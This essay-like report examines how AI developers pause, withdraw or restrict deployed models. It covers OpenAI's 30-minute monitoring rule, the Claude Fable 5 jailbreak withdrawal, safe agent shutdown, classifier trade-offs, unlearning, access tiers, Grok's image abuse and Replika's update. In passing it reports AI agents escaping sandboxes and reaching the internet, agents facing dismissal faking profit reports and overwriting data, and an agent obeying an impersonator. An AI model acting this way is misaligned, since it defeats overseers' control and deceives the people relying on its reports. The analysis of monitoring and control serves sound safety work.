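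The argument from competition is much weaker when a system already in use has a fault, such as an agent that leaks its customers' data. Evidence about deployed systems can also be ambiguous, but that need not prevent action. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It could do this because the safeguards were a much smaller burden than a pause.

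### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a more immediate trigger in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how it works:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events.
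3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising.
4. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Staff pause a training run when they are unsure, without having to prove that anything is wrong. This is sensible because interrupting one run does little harm compared with another break-in, and staff can restart the run once they understand the alert.

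The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI extended it to all tool use by its Astra model after deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which is a considerable increase and applies whether or not anything goes wrong.

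OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident to test whether the new system would have helped. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff could have used their full half hour and still had more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood.

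An incident in September is better evidence because it happened while the system was running. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI has since removed human judgement from the clearest cases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. Little is lost by automating this first step, because it takes little judgement to tell whether a model has internet access it isn't supposed to have. For research workloads, the company can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

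The half-hour deadline could pressure staff to dismiss alerts. Pausing a large run delays colleagues, while marking the alert as false ends the matter. If staff receive too many alerts, they will also have less time for each. OpenAI could check for both problems by having other people re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts.

### Rating the severity of a bypass

A company also needs to decide what to do when someone finds a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Disputed evidence of one led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic pointed out that developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale with four criteria:

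| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known and available online |

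Capability gain and breadth help an operator estimate the harm from failing to intervene, while ease and discoverability help it estimate how long it has to investigate. If one research team has privately reported a broad jailbreak, the developer may have time to retrain a classifier while the model stays in use. If someone then posts the technique on a public forum, the developer may have to restrict the model that day. The developer therefore has to keep the rating up to date.

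The proposal cannot yet serve as a trigger because Anthropic has not said how to combine the four scores or what total would require a response. It promises immediate preliminary measures only for the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, when much of the damage could already be permanent. The scale also rates misuse by people, so it would not help with an agent that takes a password on its own initiative.

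### Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgement

A company that sets its trigger in advance decides how much evidence is enough before a particular product is at stake. Staff can prepare the intervention, and outsiders can see whether the company kept its word. Without a trigger, executives can respond to each worrying result by asking for one more test.

The company can still evade a fixed trigger, most simply by controlling the count. Suppose an operator using Wald's test releases a new version every 5,000 sessions and resets the score to zero each time. A system at the intolerable rate then has about a 7 percent chance of triggering a stop before each reset. After ten versions and about 15 serious incidents, the chance that the test has stopped it at least once is only slightly above 50 percent. The operator should carry the score over unless it can show that the new version fixed the cause.

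A company can also change the rule. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had included an example figure, twice the historical rate of progress, which the company replaced with the phrase "substantially accelerating". Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or were making their rules easier to satisfy. A public explanation, such as the one Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, at least lets critics examine the reasons.

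No company could change a shared threshold alone, but such a threshold needs a measure that developers can't get around. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a iling for capability until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining. Developers also use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Pachocki therefore favours combining several measures.

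OpenAI made a related proposal a week later. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor a model's behaviour. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it falls on staff under the 30-minute rule.

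Even an honest company can choose the wrong trigger. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Missing new dangers is a widespread problem. Stelling and colleagues gave no company they assessed more than 10 percent for its plans to identify previously unknown kinds of risk.

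Case-by-case judgement copes better with surprises than a fixed trigger does, and companies can evidently stop without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic's November delays were also a matter of judgement, and came nine months after it had abandoned its pledge to pause.

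But judgement is easier to abandon quietly than a fixed rule, because nobody can point to a breach. The executives who decide whether to intervene are also responsible for the company's revenue, and they can argue that a rival's model is just as dangerous. Few frameworks give anyone the job of challenging them. Stelling and colleagues found that only one of twelve companies, Anthropic, described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and that seven had no internal audit of AI risks.

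A company can use a fixed trigger for a minor first step and judgement for anything more drastic. For example, a second unauthorised use of a password could automatically remove the coding agent's write access. Staff would then have a week to decide whether to withdraw the agent, and its write access would stay off if they failed to agree. Anyone with a good reason to restore access early could do so, but would have to explain it in writing to someone outside the product team.

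## Pausing or withdrawing a system

If the staff responsible for the coding agent withdrew it by simply refusing its requests, they might destroy evidence, leave customers without a replacement and break whatever the agent was halfway through changing. A careful pause takes more steps, and the company has to prepare some of them long before it needs them.

### Evidence, scope and a fallback

The company first copies the logs, the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, its permissions and its filter settings. It also suspends automatic deletion. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. If a company deletes such records after 30 days, investigators who learn of an incident three weeks after it happens have nine days to save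 them.

Neither the agent nor the product team should be able to alter the copies. Perez describes an experiment in which AI financial agents that faced dismissal faked profit reports and overwrote the raw data. The product team may prefer some explanations to others, so the first written account should separate what the agent did from why it might have done it.

Saving evidence shouldn't delay an urgent stop. If an agent is sending customer data to an outside address, staff should cut that connection first and collect the logs afterwards.

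The company then chooses whether to pause the agent for some customers, in some regions, for some functions or for everyone. A narrow pause disrupts users less. If the agent misbehaves only where customers have left passwords in their files, and the company can detect those files, it can pause the agent for those customers alone. If the fault could appear anywhere, the company has to stop every copy. In both cases, the investigators need to keep their own access so they can reproduce the fault.

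Customers also need something to switch to, usually an older model. The company should check that the older model doesn't have the same fault and that the servers running it can handle the extra load. New tasks can move to the older model immediately, but half-finished ones should probably wait for a person to review them, because the older model may misinterpret what the newer one was doing.

### Stopping agents in a safe order

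Perez compares stopping an agent with shutting down a chemical plant. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power may set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, backed up by an automatic shutdown system and, behind that, relief valves and physical containment. Under US workplace law, even when a federal court halts an operation that poses an imminent danger, the operators must be able to shut it down in a safe and orderly way.

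A stopped agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and the company has to deal with each of them to stop it cleanly. Suppose the coding agent is changing a database password that 30 of a customer's programs use. It has set the new password and updated 12 of the programs when the company stops it. The other 18 still have the old password, so they no longer work.

Finishing the job would take four minutes. If the agent is doing $500 of damage a minute somewhere else, letting it finish costs $2,000. Stopping it immediately costs $3,600 if each of the 18 programs is down for an hour at $200 an hour, so the company should wait. At $1,000 of damage a minute, waiting would cost $4,000, so the company should stop the agent at once. Nobody will know these figures during an incident, but the company can decide beforehand which kinds of damage justify an immediate stop.

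Machinery standards provide for both cases, as Perez notes. One category of stop removes the power immediately, and another brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing it. For an agent, a controlled stop might go like this:

1. Refuse new tasks, and prevent the agent from handing work to other agents.
2. Cancel its scheduled jobs and unsent messages.
3. Bring each task to the nearest safe point, by finishing the current step or reversing it.
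4. Save the agent's state and end the session.
5. Cancel the remaining credentials, and watch for any activity that continues.

Before the first step, staff should cancel any credentials the agent should never have had, and they should leave those needed for an orderly close until last. They also have to replace any password the agent has read, because copies may remain in its notes or logs after the session ends.

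A suspect model shouldn't control its own shutdown. Perez points out that a model only produces requests, which an ordinary program then carries out. The company can set that program to refuse every request except those for a short list of closing steps.

In many industrial plants, a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. An agent's operator could get a similar effect by using credentials that expire after a few minutes unless the control software renews them. The credentials would have to last long enough to finish a step such as the password change, because expiring partway through would cause the kind of damage the measure is meant to prevent.

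The shutdown mechanism needs protection too. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, and they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A stop command that anyone can give is also dangerous. Perez recounts that one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges on the orders of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

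Agents are harder to stop than industrial plants in at least one respect. Engineers know a plant's process in advance and can write a procedure for stopping it, while an agent may do something new in every session. So while the agent works, the software around it has to track where the agent could safely stop. Control may also be divided between the company, which can switch off the model, and the customer, who is the only one able to replace the database password.

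### Notice and the next decision

When a company pauses a system, it should quickly tell customers what has stopped, what they can use instead, which passwords to replace and who is investigating. It should share details that would help someone repeat an attack only with people who need them for the repair.

The notice should also give the date of the next decision and name the person who will make it. The company doesn't have to promise to restore the agent by that date, but customers can at least plan until then, and the named person has to make a decision.

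Staff should rehearse all this, because people don't always use a stop that is available. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people of the buttons. Perez reports that when another rider was trapped in the same escalator in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One such case is weak evidence, but drills are worth running because they take little effort.

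### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models within hours, on the government's orders. The two, released on June 9, were versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

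On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

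At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. The company's other models stayed available.

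Perez describes the directive as unpublished, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department withdrew all the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, with a new classifier to block the reported technique.

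### Was there a danger that justified the order?

The government said it acted because military intelligence services might use the models. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick named China and Russia in the letter. Harvard Law Review objects that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that no other department had to review it.

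Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports their claim that the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. The voluntary testing process under that order was not due to begin until the end of July. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that the government had warned Anthropic of the bypass and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging.

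Some people outside the government defended its approach. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless lays out the case for it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious choice was to suspend access first and settle the technical questions later. This is the usual argument for early reversible action, and it is persuasive only if the suspension does little harm and someone settles those questions soon.

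Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. When Anthropic later tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared the Amazon report, also told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents.

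A reasonable answer to this objection is that a safeguard that fails on something harmless may also fail on something dangerous, so the first bypass can be a warning even if it reveals nothing new. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, accepts that argument for many other cases but not this one, and proposes a test on real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. If someone using the bypass on Fable 5 did better at exploiting the flaw than someone using a weaker model, the bypass would be a real danger.

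On the public evidence, it probably was not much of one, and the withdrawal prevented little harm. Officials could not have been sure of that on Friday afternoon, but a weekend pause to run a test like this would have been much easier to justify than a pause with no end date.

### What decided its scope and length

Anthropic might not have kept the models in use even if it had been able to check nationality. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by thezvi, Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the order meant Anthropic couldn't offer the model at all.

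The pause on Mythos 5 could have been narrower from the start, because the system's few users were known organisations. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the June 26 letter exempted a list of named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement. The government could have written much the same list two weeks earlier, and the defenders on it could have kept working. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned early that such controls might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

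Anthropic might also have avoided the order by acting first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. That is one side's account, but thezvi, who thinks the government's reasons were nonsense, agrees that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued. Refusing a short pause on its own terms exposed the company to the risk of a longer one under someone else's control. Anthropic was already sending blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have sent that model a wider range of coding requests for a few days.

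The pause lasted about 18 days, and no one had set its length in advance. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Users had only prediction markets to estimate a return date, and in mid-June these put the chance of a return by July 1 at 55 percent.

Safety work took up part of that time. Anthropic trained the new classifier, and Lutnick said he withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But the two sides also bargained. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic promised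 officials earlier access to future models, computing power for their research and staff to work with them. It is hard to tell how many of the 18 days the repair required.

### What a sudden withdrawal costs users

The best measurements come from Italy, where the data protection authority restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. The authority's concerns included a recent data leak, the use of personal data in training and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored their access on April 28.

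David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected hourly GitHub output from more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, so that a Europe-wide slowdown would not look like an effect of the block. Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered.

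The programmers' output may have recovered because they got around the block, rather than because they learned to work without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy's Google searches and its use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same pattern before the block. They found that use of tools for getting around censorship rose significantly. Much of the lost output may therefore have been time people spent regaining access.

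The drop of half is also less certain than it looks. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same researchers used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and got mixed results. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Both studies concern a chatbot that was four months old when the block began, so they can't be used to estimate how much a company would lose by withdrawing an agent that runs part of its daily work.

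The evidence of what was lost in June 2026 is mostly testimony, with little measurement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the loss of Fable 5 "deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. But the model had been out for only three days and Opus 4.8 was still available, so most people lost an improvement they had barely begun to use. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes a more serious complaint. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and dozens of them warned that it could weaken American cyber defences. Companies had been using Mythos to find flaws in software before attackers did, but nobody has shown how many flaws went unrepaired because of the 18 days.

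### How a pause goes wrong

An operator can watch for several kinds of failure while the system is off:

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Copies or agents keep running | Requests still arrive from the paused version, or someone is still using its old credentials |
| The fallback has the same fault | The same kind of incident appears in the fallback's logs |
| Users move to less safe systems | Use of bypass tools rises, or customers sign contracts with suppliers that have weaker safeguards |
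| Evidence disappears | Investigators can't replay the incident, or the logs end at the shutdown |
| Nobody has set criteria for return | Decision dates pass without a decision, or each clean result leads to a request for a different test |

Copies are easy to miss when several companies supply the same model. Fable 5 was available from Anthropic and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a complete withdrawal had to include all four.

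The Fable 5 withdrawal also had a problem with its fallback. Opus 4.8, which stayed in use throughout, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If the behaviour in the Amazon report was itself dangerous, people could still get it from the same company on the night of the withdrawal. The order made more sense as a precaution against something worse that Fable 5 might do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

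Abrupt withdrawals may make users harder to protect next time, because some may switch to systems that a later withdrawal would not reach, such as open-weight models, which no one can recall. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, said that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models, according to an interview in The Verge quoted by thezvi. Lawfare reports that a Japanese company, Sakana, advertised its new model as free of the risk of export controls, and that the defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to use open-weight models. Both companies had a commercial interest in these claims, and nobody has published figures on how many customers moved.

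Having a second supplier is sensible for a business. The law firm Steptoe advised against letting anything critical depend on a single model. If an operator's own fallback can serve as the second supplier, its customers have less reason to move to systems the operator doesn't control.

Leaving out the criteria for a system's return is the easiest failure to prevent. Within two weeks of restricting ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority published a list of changes that OpenAI had to make, most of them by April 30. The service was back two days before that deadline.

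## Restricting what a system can do

When Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it replaced the pause with a restriction, the new classifier. A restriction usually disrupts users far less than a pause. It works only if the operator can separate the dangerous use from other uses and people can't easily bypass it.

### Limits around the model and changes inside it

An operator can restrict a model by adding limits to the software around it or by changing its weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes methods its members use for each.

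| Restriction | What it does | How the operator lifts it | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Blocks requests or answers that look dangerous | Changes a setting | Unusual requests get past it, and harmless ones set it off |
| Tool permissions | Keep an agent away from, say, a network or a customer's files | Grants the permission again | The agent finds another route |
| Rate limit | Caps how often someone can use the system | Raises the cap | A single use may do the damage |
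| Verified-user tier | Reserves a function for approved people | Approves more people | Someone steals or misuses an approved account |
| Training to refuse | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | Retrains the model or returns to older weights | Disguised requests still succeed |
| Removal of knowledge | Alters the weights so that the model can't supply certain information | Retrains the model or returns to older weights | The knowledge comes back |

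The first four limits are quick to apply because they are settings in ordinary software. Staff can impose one on a single customer in minutes, watch the effect and remove it the same afternoon. These limits don't change the model's weights, so what testers have learned about the model remains true.

Changing the weights takes longer. The company has to train a new version, check that it hasn't become worse at something else, and release it to all users. Training a new classifier also takes time, as it did for Fable 5.

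GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, combines the two approaches. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. Changing the weights through training was slow, but OpenAI can now tighten the limit for one account as it would with a filter.

Refusals are still imperfect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got past the refusals, OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

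### Removing knowledge from a model

It would be better if the model had never learned the dangerous information, but filtering its training data comes too late for a system already in use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that filtering also removes useful knowledge, because the same research on pathogens can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Even after filtering, a model may combine harmless facts into a dangerous method.

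A developer could also train a specialised model from a general one, such as a model that can diagnose diseases but lacks the knowledge needed to make a bioweapon. Nobody has established how reliably this keeps out unwanted abilities, and the developer would have to maintain a separate model for each field.

For a model already in use, the relevant method is unlearning, further training meant to erase particular knowledge. The Forum warns that people may be able to reverse it with modest effort, and that a model may infer the missing facts from related ones it still has. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) and recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before the removal. The methods had mostly made the information harder to reach instead of deleting it.

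The operator can't easily undo unlearning for a customer with a legitimate need, but an attacker who gets hold of the weights may be able to. Unlearning is more useful on a hosted model than on an open-weight model, because the operator of a hosted model keeps outsiders away from the weights and can add other limits. According to the Forum, developers currently rely more on measures applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

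### Fable 5's replacement classifier

Fable 5's classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous, such as one for a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. To leave a safety margin, they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches the harmless requests in the margin first, and still can't get help with an attack. Anthropic classes the technique in the Amazon report as this minor kind of jailbreak. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on June 30, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model.

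Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The 99 percent figure applies to one technique that the developers already knew about when they trained the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a technique nobody has reported yet. By Anthropic's own account, the known technique gave access only to routine defensive work, so the classifier mainly blocks something the company considers harmless. The classifier also wrongly flags more requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

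An invented example shows how large that number can be. Suppose programmers send a service 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier blocks 99 percent of the dangerous requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones:

- Dangerous requests blocked: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- Harmless requests blocked: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The classifier blocks about 101 harmless requests for each dangerous one, even though it classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly. If only one request in a million were dangerous, that ratio would be about 10,100 to one.

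Widening the margin blocks many more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one than the averages above. Suppose a wider margin raises the share of dangerous requests blocked to 99.9 percent and the share of harmless ones to 3 percent. Every ten days, the classifier then blocks nine more dangerous requests and about 200,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 22,000 additional harmless requests for each additional dangerous one.

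If each wrongly blocked request wastes 50 cents of a programmer's time, the original classifier costs about $50 per dangerous request stopped, and the wider margin costs about $11,000 for each additional one. The higher cost is reasonable for stopping a request that could lead to an attack on a hospital, but not for stopping one more scam message. Sending blocked requests to an older model, as Anthropic does, lowers the cost of each mistake, which makes a wider margin easier to justify.

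These rates are per request, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier needs a limit on repeated attempts. But if the operator suspended every account after five blocked requests, a programmer who sends 200 harmless requests a day would lose access on about the third day.

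False alarms are worse for agents, because one task can involve hundreds of requests. If each request has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an agent that makes 200 requests has an 87 percent chance of at least one. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt long-running tasks and work not obviously related to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops.

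Restrictions are likely to block security staff most, because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Developers have responded by giving approved defenders more access than everyone else.

### Access tiers from the first day

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 from launch by reserving it for selected partners. A restriction that exists from the first day doesn't take away access anyone already had, and the company can loosen it as it learns more.

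OpenAI did something similar with Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version helps with defensive tasks such as security code review but blocks more advanced tasks such as creating exploits. A small group of testers got the full cyber functions. According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes as a tier for approved defenders, with safeguards adapted to their work.

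OpenAI says it will do this once it is confident that Astra has "the right calibration". That leaves the company much discretion, and Fortune notes that OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue. A published maximum for false alarms and successful jailbreaks would make the decision easier to check.

On September 30, 2026, Google withheld an entire model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that trusted defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails while the company adjusted the safeguards for everyone else. About two weeks later, Google opened the model to paying customers worldwide, while free users still had to wait, according to Digital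 Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

The second of those limits differs from requiring a paid subscription because the defenders had to pass a background check, not just have a credit card. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also requires them to confine access to their internal security teams and track each employee's use, and forbids them to share or resell access.

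Even careful vetting gets less effective as a tier grows. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners in the programme. If each had a 1 percent annual chance of losing control of an account, Google should expect six or seven such losses a year. The company can limit the damage by watching for unusual use and cancelling accounts quickly. A tier also doesn't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions while working for a trustworthy customer, so approved users need monitoring as well.

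### Grok's image functions

xAI restricted the image functions of its chatbot, Grok, only after people had used them to do harm on a large scale. Grok has an account on X, a social network that xAI owns, and users could ask it in public to alter a photograph. From late December 2025, many asked it to undress women and children.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. It conservatively estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, put the number of sexualized images at over three million, including more than 23,000 of children.

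X imposed its first restriction on January 8, when it began accepting image requests to the Grok account only from paying users. The number of images fell significantly. But Gold (2026), in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*, found that anyone could still use an "edit image" button on X, or generate images for free in Grok's app and on its website. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that X had merely made creating unlawful images a premium service.

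X announced a broader restriction in mid-January. *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the Grok account would no longer edit photos for any user to put real people in revealing clothing, and that X would block such images entirely where they were illegal. They were illegal in Britain, but The Verge found that people there could still make them with free accounts.

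The restriction mostly worked on the public account, where Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images with leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction did not cover Grok's app or website.

For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told it that the people pictured had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent) in mid-January and for 29 of 43 (67 percent) at the end of the month. The drop could easily be chance in samples this small. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so an effective restriction was technically possible.

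In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform.

X's measures did some good, since the public posting of these images was a large part of the harm. But they applied mainly where the public could see the results, and people could still use the same capability in other ways. xAI could have switched off the editing of photographs of people everywhere until it had a working filter. This would have paused only one feature, and Grok could have continued to answer questions and write text. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, sensibly welcomed the January change and kept its investigation open.

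### Harm from a restriction: Replika in 2023

A restriction can also hurt the people who used the function it removes. In February 2023, the AI companion app Replika removed erotic conversations. Many users considered themselves to be in a relationship with their companion, which suddenly began rejecting their sexual advances.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They found that the change made users feel their companion had lost its identity. Users who felt this way were more likely to mourn the companion and think less of the new version, and the researchers' experiments supported this explanation. In another part of the research, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

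The evidence on the update comes partly from Reddit posts, and upset users are more likely to post. It shows that a restriction can cause real grief, but not how many users felt it. The operator can't fully undo this harm. Replika restored the function in March 2023 for people who had joined before February, but they had already spent weeks without it.

Replika may still have had good reasons to limit sexual conversations, especially with children. But it could have closed the feature to new users first, and given existing adult users some warning and an explanation. Operators will probably overlook such precautions if they assume a restriction is harmless because the system stays on.

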